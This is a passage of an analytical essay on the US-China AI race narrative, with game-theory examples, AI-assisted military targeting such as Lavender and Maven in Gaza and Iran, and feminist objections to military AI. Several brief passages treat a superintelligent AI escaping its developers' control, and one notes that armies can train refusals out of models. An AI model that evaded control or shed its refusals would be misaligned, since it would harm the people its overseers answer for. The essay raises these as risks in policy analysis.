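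Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor can create a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and treats every new round of spending as evidence that the race is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower. Transformer quotes him as calling the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

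There is some evidence that the narrative affects people in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how a document written for Americans could weaken people in Beijing who favour restraint.

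There is also a tension in Ó hÉigeartaigh's position. American officials and executives have talked about an AI race since 2017, but by his own account China is still not racing to AGI, which suggests that the narrative creates a race slowly, if at all. He can reply that export controls and talk of dominance may yet change Chinese policy. That is a reasonable warning, but it is weaker than the claim that the narrative has already created a race.

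### Two states deciding whether to race

A small example shows when belief in a race would matter. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. The numbers below are invented and show how much one state values each outcome. The same numbers apply to the other state with the roles reversed.

| This state's choice | The rival restrains | The rival races |
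|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, worth 4 to each. Holding back while the rival races is the worst, worth 0. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint does at least as well as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least two thirds.

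Suppose each state starts 80 percent confident that the other will hold back. Restraint has an expected value of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then politicians and companies in both countries insist for a few years that the other side is racing, and confidence falls to 50 percent. Restraint now has an expected value of 2 and racing 2.5, so both states race and each gets 2. Neither wanted this or had hostile plans, yet each can now point to the other's programme as proof that the warnings were correct.

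If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Both states therefore race whatever anyone says about the other, and the narrative makes no difference. They still get 2 each when they could have had 4, but more trust would not help. They would need an agreement that made racing alone less attractive, for instance by punishing it.

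Game theorists call the original version a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and the altered one a prisoner's dilemma. The critics' claim is plausible if the United States and China are in a trust dilemma and false if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. As the payoff for racing alone rises toward the level that creates a prisoner's dilemma, a state quickly needs more confidence that its rival will hold back. If racing alone is worth 3.5, for example, the state must be 80 percent sure of this before restraint makes sense, so a little suspicion is enough to start a race.

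The example ignores that trust depends on what a rival does as well as on what people say about it, so a fall from 80 to 50 percent might be a correct reading of the evidence. It also leaves out actors other than states. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that the race to AGI is between American companies, those companies would keep racing even if Washington trusted Beijing completely, unless the government restrained them.

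### Superintelligence as a reason to race

The usual explanation for why racing alone would be worth so much is decisive strategic advantage, the dominance that some of Biden's officials expected the first AGI to bring. According to *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea to argue for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

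This is why some critics object to warnings about superintelligence as well as to talk about China. If people believe a machine will soon be able to defeat any army, they have an overwhelming reason to build it first. In the example, the warning raises the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to argue for accepting more danger from military AI than the public has agreed to.

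Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, makes a similar charge from inside security studies. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he points out that the companies building AI and the contractors building AI weapons gain from both hopes and fears about AI. Visions of an AGI paradise and of an AGI apocalypse are equally "useful for selling AI products and policies". He criticises a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, who predict that states will rush to be first and face an existential security dilemma. Lindsay says they contradict themselves by describing AI as both a source of order and a destabilising force. That isn't much of a contradiction, because a technology could upset one order and then support another.

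In November 2025, Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. AI has advanced too quickly since then for anyone to rely on that estimate. His argument about motives doesn't depend on it. But people can profit from a true warning, so defence contractors' motives are weak evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

The charge also conflates very different warnings. Lindsay himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superhuman AI built under present conditions to kill everyone and wants an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Anyone who accepts that view has no reason to build such an AI first. Belief in superintelligence is a reason to race only for people who also believe its builder could control it.

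Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premise of decisive advantage, often used to justify racing, undermines the case for it. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any military and that governments know this, then ask what would happen if the United States tried to build it.

China and Russia would see a project that might soon make their nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, and they would have good reason to sabotage it or even attack the data centres before it was finished. The United States could hope that they didn't notice, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or it could keep the race so close that its rivals still expected to win and didn't attack, but then it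 would have no safety margin, which people often give as a reason for getting ahead. Espionage makes matters worse, because the project could keep its lead only by preventing leaks, which would give its rivals more reason to attack.

Even if a country avoided war, it would still have to control its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would bring decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up. But such rapid improvement would also give researchers the least time to work out how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so the race could easily end the liberal democracy it was meant to save from China.

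Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, and their illustrative payoffs favor restraint much more than the ones above. Mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraining alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The result depends on how bad they think it would be to "win". An official who expected to control superintelligence and avoid a war would rate racing alone above 10, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again.

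Officials may also race while fully aware of the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government believes that its own superintelligence would escape control with a probability of 10 percent. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with results just as bad for the United States. Racing then looks like the smaller risk. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. But if US officials put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at only 5 percent, they would do better to hold back. Evidence about Beijing's intentions is therefore more useful here than another argument about the dangers of AI.

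AGI may also fail to give any country a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country planning to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan in realistic conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off the internet. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent might still attack first. If Fearon and Mueller are both right, exaggerated claims about superintelligence could help cause a war over an advantage that no country was likely to gain.

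Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. She worries most about a long period in which governments don't know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, and governments that think they are racing for dominance are unlikely to offer it.

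### The case that the competition is real

The best argument for taking the contest seriously holds even if neither side ever dominates the other. Bill Drexel makes it in *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank where Schmidt gave his 2017 speech. He argues that the competition will help to decide how armies use AI, how much power states have over their citizens, what people consider acceptable in human genetics, and how well the world handles catastrophic risks from AI. On this view, it matters a great deal whether a democracy or an authoritarian state has more influence.

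Drexel accepts that many of these problems call for cooperation between the superpowers, but he sees little prospect of it and blames Chinese "diplomatic intransigence". He also thinks near-equal capabilities are dangerous because they would probably set off a race to the bottom in norms. He therefore wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible while continuing to promote rules for military AI. In the two-state example, he would put *p* well below two thirds and say that China had earned the distrust.

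Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke read Chinese conduct differently. They note that leading Chinese experts, with government support, set up a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025 and proposed a framework for cooperation. The international network of institutes had left Chinese bodies out, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. But Beijing could offer to cooperate on safety either because it wants to or because it can make the offer without giving anything up. Accepting inspections or limits that required sacrifices would be more convincing evidence that it wants to cooperate.

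China and the United States are both developing military AI. The Conversation's *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons* reported in 2018 that the Chinese armed forces were working on a range of military uses for AI, partly to exploit weaknesses in American forces, though Beijing had not yet set out a coherent strategy. Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. The University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute quotes the January 2026 strategy of Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, to create "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Hegseth has also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Chinese planners could conclude from these statements that there is a competition, without hearing it from American technology companies.

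Chinese AI companies are also close behind American ones. In January 2026, another Lowy Institute article described them as in dogged pursuit, with a gap that narrows and widens slightly. Because the Chinese models are free to download, they have found customers overseas, including American technology companies. The article adds that if American laboratories built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, and the United States could not keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

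Such a close pursuit is evidence that the rivalry is real. It also supports Arbel and Tokson's view that leads in AI are hard to keep. It is a problem for Drexel, because the near-equality he fears may be close despite years of American efforts to prevent it. A small lead would bring dominance only if AI research started to accelerate itself, and a government counting on that would have to take Katzke and Futerman's warnings about control seriously.

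Armies also have to put their models to use, and Scharre describes the military contest as an "adoption competition" that favors the country whose armed forces do this better. If he is right, a country with slightly weaker models could still do better because its officers knew what to use them for and when not to trust them. Beating China to the next model, or outspending it, would then matter less than people on both sides of the argument tend to assume.

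Adoption has its own dangers, and Scharre thinks belief in a race makes them worse, because an army afraid of falling behind may field systems it hasn't properly tested. This part of the self-fulfilling prophecy can come true even if nobody wins the race or builds superintelligence. But haste has other causes. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The Osprey had no rival aircraft, and the programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

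## How the demand for speed justifies AI targeting

Armies can rush the decision to attack by using AI to shorten the time between spotting a possible target and striking it. In April 2025, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) told the UN Secretary-General that armies had partly created the "need" for speed behind AI-enabled targeting.

### "Decision-advantage"

ICRAC disputes the argument, made by supporters of AI-enabled targeting, that an army must produce targets faster to gain "decision-advantage", the ability to decide and act before the enemy can respond. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, gave a typical version of this argument in March 2026, when he said that AI helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

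If one army halves the time it takes to find and hit a target, its rival has to catch up or risk losing its forces first, which gives the first army grounds to go faster still. ICRAC calls this logic circular, and it resembles the security dilemma. ICRAC adds that nobody has shown what the extra speed achieves, and describes the link between fast targeting and military success, or longer-term political results, as "questionable at best".

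The doubt about whether speed brings results is the more important objection, because the need for speed can be real even if it is circular. ICRAC (2024) more or less accepted this in an earlier submission on autonomous weapons. It wrote that if two swarms of armed machines met, one side could lose its systems through a delay of a few seconds, so both sides would feel strong pressure to counterattack before a human had time to think. An army in that position can't safely slow down alone, which is an argument for a treaty. But if faster targeting doesn't help to win wars, the army takes extra risk for little gain. ICRAC's 2025 submission doesn't compare fast and slow campaigns, so it raises this doubt but leaves the armies to answer it.

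The circular logic also fits some wars better than others. Hamas had no known equivalent of Israel's targeting software, so fear of a faster opponent doesn't explain why Israel wanted so many targets so quickly.

### ICRAC's five concerns

ICRAC also objects to how these systems select people, and it cites research on Israel's tools in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes one called Lavender, which scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Another, the Gospel, lists buildings to attack. A third, Where's Daddy?, tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when a marked person reaches a particular place, which press reports say is often the family home.

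ICRAC's first concern is with the training data. A model learns to identify fighters from examples that people have labelled, and labels such as "operative" or "affiliate" have no clear boundary. According to Fortune (2024), Israeli officers said the data behind Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers. A model trained on such examples could learn to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy.

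The second concern is surveillance. The tools need data on everyone to find a few suspects, and ICRAC cites Human Rights Watch's finding that they apparently rely on constant Israeli surveillance of all Palestinians in Gaza. Some of that data dates from before the war, and Human Rights Watch considers the way Israel collected it incompatible with human rights law.

ICRAC then objects to a change in what makes someone a target. Soldiers used to look for an observable threat, such as a person carrying a weapon, whereas these systems "discover" threats through statistics. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses a technique called positive unlabeled learning. Developers give an algorithm data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger group it knows little about. The algorithm finds traits the suspects share and searches for them in everyone else. Yossi Sariel, the head of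 Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book. The traits he suggested included belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. None of these is a hostile act, and the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian.

Searching a whole population also turns a low error rate into a large number of mistakes. Suppose a tool scores a million civilians and wrongly flags only 1 percent of them. It has then marked 10,000 civilians as fighters, and if the armed group has 30,000 members and the tool finds them all, a quarter of the names on its list are wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

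The fourth concern is that patterns from the past may not hold in a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a separate body from ICRAC, made the same point in its 2025 submission. Fighters change their behaviour to surprise the enemy, so training data can lose its value soon after the fighting starts. Civilians also change their behaviour. Moving house and switching phones may be unusual in peacetime, but many people do both under bombardment, and a model that still treats these as suspicious will flag people for fleeing.

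ICRAC's last concern is volume. Israeli officers have said publicly that their tools let them generate in days as many targets as once took a year. ICRAC argues that this pace undermines human checking, increases the potential for civilian harm and leaves less room to calm a conflict by other means. The demand for volume can also affect who is listed as a target. According to press reports that Human Rights Watch cites, officers set the score above which Lavender marks someone as a target. If they run short of targets, they can lower that score, but the names this adds will be the least certain ones.

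### What is known about Lavender

The best-known figures come from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. The system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In a passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, Abraham reports that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence, although it knew the system erred in about 10 percent of cases. One source spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was male.

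All of these figures come from the testimony of officers whom +972 did not name, and Fortune could not verify what they said. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of their own routine, although others also spoke of spending only seconds.

Human Rights Watch drew on public statements, interviews, press reports and data the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. But it couldn't document when or where officers had used any of the tools, or how much other intelligence they had consulted.

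The IDF, Israel's military, denied the main allegation in a statement to the Guardian. It said it had no AI system for picking out terrorists or predicting who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and the army must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians.

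Much of this is compatible with Abraham's report. The IDF described its rules, the officers described what they did, and armies don't always follow their rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly consistent. The main disagreement is over whether anyone properly vets a target after the machine identifies it.

The denial that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to believe. In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of AI at the signals intelligence unit presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the unit first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

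### Twenty seconds for each target

If an AI system proposes 100 targets and one officer spends 20 seconds approving or rejecting each, the officer finishes in 33 minutes. At 30 minutes each, which might be enough to read the underlying intelligence and find out who else is in the building, the officer needs 50 hours. If 10 of the 100 proposals are wrong, in line with Lavender's reported error rate, an officer who checks only that the targets are men will approve every error that involves a man.

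A longer review is possible but takes more staff time. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which fifty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about 46 days. Using Lavender therefore didn't require officers to approve targets in 20 seconds. If they did so, it was because their commanders wanted more targets than the available staff could check properly, and wanted them sooner.

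A human formally makes the decision in both cases. Human Rights Watch accepts that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, because a human decides whether to attack and carries out that decision. But in its 2024 submission, ICRAC calls human control meaningful only if the people responsible understand the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, can react if it changes, have adequate time, and have a quick way to stop the attack. An officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen clearly lacks adequate time and probably doesn't meet the other conditions.

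Stop Killer Robots argues that strikes with only nominal human approval "do not sit far from" strikes by autonomous weapons. Engineers could also connect a target list directly to an armed drone, removing the step in which an officer approves each name.

More time would not solve the whole problem. People tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it (automation bias), and the Red Cross warns that stress makes this worse. An officer with half an hour might still defer to the system. The share of proposals that officers reject would be better evidence of how well they review them, but Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, points out in its 2025 submission that the public knows little about this for the systems in Gaza. If a tool is wrong one time in ten and officers reject almost nothing, they are not catching its errors. If they reject a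 tenth of its proposals, someone would still need to assess afterwards whether those were the wrong ones. IEMed (2025), a research institute on the Mediterranean, lists a lack of such assessments among the concerns about Israel's targeting.

### The military case for speed

Armies usually defend decision-support software by saying that it makes attacks more precise. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel's military claimed the Gospel identified enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but that critics called the system unproven at best. By then Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in about ten weeks.

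The Red Cross takes seriously the possibility that AI could make targeting more precise. Software could track where civilians are, recognise the emblems that mark protected buildings, or help a commander choose a weapon that does less damage to the surrounding area. But armies would have to ask for such tools, and Larry Lewis, who has advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that they rarely do.

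There is little evidence that AI has made attacks more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined Somalia, where US special forces received software from Project Maven in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found nothing to suggest that the software had reduced it. The number of strikes that involved Maven is still secret, and other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. The Somali record therefore undermines the claim of greater precision but doesn't show that AI caused more deaths.

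A 2019 strike in Syria shows how software can work as designed and still contribute to a disaster. During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it had not identified who was inside or whether they were a threat.

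The argument for speed is much stronger when soldiers are defending themselves. Patricia Brennan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, makes it in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). She cites the head of Air Force special operations, who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The figure is the commander's own estimate, but warnings that fast could clearly save lives. Haste is also easier to accept in warnings than in targeting, because a false warning may only make a crew take a detour, while a false target can get a family killed. Brennan also wants analysts who know when to question the AI's output.

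Defenders of AI can also correctly point out that humans make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. That is a reason to want better tools, but also a reason to worry about speed, because a faster war would put more people under the same pressure. Lewis said that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He argued that AI that simply copies existing procedures can speed up the error, and that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

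### The "AI-first" strategy and the war in Iran

ICRAC didn't quote any government that justified speed by pointing to a race, but nine months later the US government gave that justification. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued its "AI-first" strategy on 9 January as a memo from Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He didn't name China or any other rival, or mention harm to civilians.

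Hegseth mostly wanted the military to adopt AI faster. He told officials to get new commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a monthly board with the power to waive any requirement that was not in statute. Units that held exercises without meaningful use of AI could face a review of their funding. None of these measures requires an army to choose targets faster. But the strategy also extends the race argument to targeting through one of its seven leading projects, which would develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning carrying out the steps that lead to a strike.

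Seven weeks later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Officers may have had longer than 86 seconds to consider each target, since many people work in parallel and planners had probably prepared part of the list before the war. The Maven Smart System was at the centre of the operation. This platform, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Brennan reports that Anthropic's model Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning within it. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gave it long-term status, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

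On the first day a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If they are right, the disaster involved both old data and hurried checking, much as ICRAC had feared. Until the Pentagon releases its own findings, nobody outside the military can say how much the software contributed.

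The war is also the best available test of ICRAC's doubt that speed brings success. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. But almost nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. According to Axios, Cooper told officials in Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

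One war can't show that speed is useless, and a slower campaign might have gone worse. But the result suggests that American forces could hit targets much faster than their leaders could turn the damage into a political settlement, a problem that better targeting software would not have fixed.

Other armed forces are adopting similar tools anyway. Brennan cites a report that US commanders used a system like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets among Houthi forces in Yemen. The commanders have also announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

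In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes together and be the country's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Under a memo of 30 November, it is to begin operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't pass legislation.

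They argue for the command on the basis of cost as well as speed. They want large numbers of cheap unmanned systems that can defeat expensive weapons. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

"Unmanned" can describe a drone that a person steers throughout its flight, so the plan doesn't specify how many of these machines will choose their own targets. For any that do, officers will have to make their checks before launch, because nobody will review individual targets, even for 20 seconds.

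## The feminist case against all military use of AI

More time to check each target would address part of ICRAC's complaint, but it wouldn't satisfy WILPF. In the group's April 2025 submission to the UN, Acheson argues that armies should not use AI at all. Human feeling and judgement restrain some violence, Acheson writes, and machines have neither. Acheson adds that technology carries its makers' assumptions about gender, race and acceptable harm, that sorting people by their data dehumanises them, and that companies profit from selling the same tools for borders, policing and war. Acheson concludes that rules can't contain these harms, so governments should prohibit military use of AI.

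A year earlier, WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) had called only for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, though the UN had asked only about those weapons. Acheson reused some of the submission's language. Both texts warn of a "perfect killing machine" without empathy or conscience, a description that fits a weapon that picks its own targets much better than software for planning deliveries.

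### Emotion as a restraint on violence

Acheson's first premise is that soldiers' capacity to feel pity, hesitate or refuse an order prevents some killing, whereas a machine would just carry out its program. The psychology behind this premise comes from *AI, war and (in)humanity* (Wilson, 2025), an article on a Red Cross blog. Wilson treats emotion as part of moral reasoning, something people need to judge a situation and control themselves.

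Soldiers also have to tell fighters from civilians, and from fighters who are trying to surrender. Acheson quotes Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School, who says this can depend on reading a person's tone of voice, face and body language. Charles Dunlap, a now retired US Air Force lawyer, doubted in 1999 that an algorithm could ever replace a commander's judgement, but a view that old is poor evidence of what AI can recognise now. The point about mercy is stronger, because a system could correctly identify a surrender and still feel nothing for the person surrendering.

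Acheson also expects AI to make wars easier to start. Drone operators can already kill from thousands of miles away without facing immediate retaliation. Their leaders risk fewer soldiers, and people in the country under attack suffer more of the harm.

One objection is that fear, anger and revenge also make soldiers kill. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whose work on drone strikes Acheson cites, argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised human. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and often misjudge what they see. Some supporters of autonomous weapons add that robots would not rape.

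Acheson argues that machines would have no compassion, in reply to the claim that they would follow the laws of war better because they have no emotions. Other critics have a better answer. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, points out that armed groups use rape against civilians as a weapon of war. Unlike a robot, a soldier can refuse an order to commit it. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, make a similar point about killing in general. They link systematic killing to some of the darkest episodes in history, and argue that people who expect autonomous weapons to be more humane are too idealistic about how they would work in war.

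Machines don't get angry, so they might prevent a massacre by soldiers avenging a friend. But a planned campaign of extermination needs thousands of people to cooperate, any of whom may refuse, warn the victims or testify afterwards, and automation lets a government manage with fewer of them. Commercial AI models now refuse some requests, but an army that controls a model can train the refusals out of it.

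Acheson's premise is therefore a good reason why any decision to kill should involve people who can refuse. It doesn't prove that emotion reduces violence overall, and it doesn't apply to software that orders spare parts.

### Unreliable but destructive

Acheson also describes AI as a technology that invents facts, misreads data and behaves in ways its designers can't predict. This seems to conflict with the idea of AI as a perfect killing machine. Acheson responds by citing Dan McQuillan, the author of *Resisting AI*, who wrote that AI in weapons is dangerous "exactly because AI is a bit crap". In McQuillan's view, AI fails at socially useful work but suits violent destruction, where the people using it see wrongly identified targets as a bonus.

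The two claims are compatible. A tool that often confuses civilians with fighters is poorly suited to lawful targeting, but it can still give an air force a thousand buildings to bomb overnight. It would be much less useful to an army trying to hit a few specific people. McQuillan's answer therefore works only for armies that don't much care whom they kill. Some armies fit that description, but critics would have to show this case by case.

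Some of the evidence for unreliability is also out of date. Acheson cites a September 2024 news report that AI was "worse than humans in every way at summarising information", and models have improved a lot since. But WILPF's case doesn't depend on that evidence, because the group would also object to accurate systems.

### Assumptions built into the machine

The reason comes partly from feminist research on technology. In the 1980s Cynthia Cockburn studied workplaces that were adopting new machines, and found that women tended to operate them while men designed and maintained them. Judy Wajcman, who wrote *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991), argued that technology is not only a set of objects but also embodies a culture, including its beliefs and desires. Acheson draws on such work for the idea that gender relations are "materialised in technology".

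In *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, Acheson explains that people often define gender partly through technology, and that weapons made in a militarised culture will reflect that culture whatever the engineer's gender. This doesn't mean that machines are masculine by nature. Acheson had made the feminist case at length in two October 2020 papers, one on patriarchy and one on gender-based violence. According to *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2020), campaigners should seek a ban on autonomous weapons but also confront the policies that make violence more abstract and devalue human life.

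The assumptions in an AI system come from a small group of programmers and the even smaller group that instructs them. Someone has to decide, for instance, how many wrong names on a target list are acceptable, and that is a judgement about whose deaths matter. Bias can also come from the data. *Smashing the Patriarchy* (Conway, 2020) cites a US government study in which facial recognition falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

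Better training data may shrink that gap, but it would leave a second problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Being Weaponised* (Varella, 2025), WILPF's Laura Varella reports an argument by Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International. A police force could have a system that is 99.9 percent accurate and still use it mostly against Black and Brown communities. Suppose police scan 100,000 innocent people in one district and 10,000 in another, and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand in both. The heavily policed district gets 100 false alarms and the other gets 10, although the software treats everyone alike. (These numbers are invented.)

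A defender of military AI could reply that software is easier to correct than people. Auditors can test a program on thousands of faces and have its makers fix it, but they can't do that with the prejudices of thousands of officers. Acheson answers that the largest AI producers are rejecting attempts to reduce bias, and mentions that the US has removed fairness from its work on AI safety. This is a fair criticism of the companies and the US government, but it also implies that a government that cared about bias could reduce it.

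### People as data

In WILPF's view, even an unbiased system would reduce people to data points that a machine sorts and acts on, which campaigners call digital dehumanisation. Varella writes that the machine treats a person as just data about things like appearance, home, family and social ties. Acheson calls AI a "categorisation machine" and compares it with "signature strikes", in which the United States used drones to attack people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, often without knowing who they were. Acheson also objects to the belief behind such strikes that a person's skin colour, ethnicity, gender or address makes them dangerous.

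The objection to dehumanisation is strongest when applied to the surveillance involved in AI targeting. Unlike an unguided shell, a targeting system can follow people home. It also harms people it never selects, who have to live under surveillance and avoid looking suspicious. The objection applies to policing as much as to war. It is less clear that AI makes the killing itself more dehumanising, since war was impersonal long before computers. A gunner shelling a town knows nothing about the people in it, and it is hard to see why being killed by an unguided shell is more dignified than being killed by an AI-targeted one.

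Much of what Acheson writes about gender-based violence concerns men. Armies often treat civilian men as militants because of their sex and age. They may do this when choosing a target, deciding whether a strike is acceptable, or counting the dead. Conway cites the CIA, which during the Obama years counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Acheson's more recent example is the reported check in Gaza that a target was male.

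Acheson calls this gender-based violence even when nobody involved hates men, because the attacker uses gender as a proxy for guilt. The assumption that men are natural fighters also makes their lives seem more expendable and exposes them to forced recruitment. It supports the belief that women are weak and need protection, which helps keep women out of politics.

The CIA's counting rule, however, was a policy that officials could have applied by hand. AI didn't create the assumption behind the rule, but it can apply that assumption to a whole population at once and hide it in code that few people ever read.

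### Militarised masculinity and security as care

WILPF shares other critics' concerns about bias, surveillance and lost judgement, but its argument is distinctively feminist in explaining why governments want these weapons. Feminists use the term "militarised masculinity" for an ideal that ties manhood to strength, dominance and a willingness to use force. Acheson draws on the work of Carol Cohn, who began studying American nuclear strategists in 1984 and found that their language was heavily gendered. Acheson writes that people in this culture treat acquiring nuclear weapons as strong and rational, and dismiss disarmament as weak, feminine and emotional. Proposals for restraint therefore start at a disadvantage, whatever their merits.

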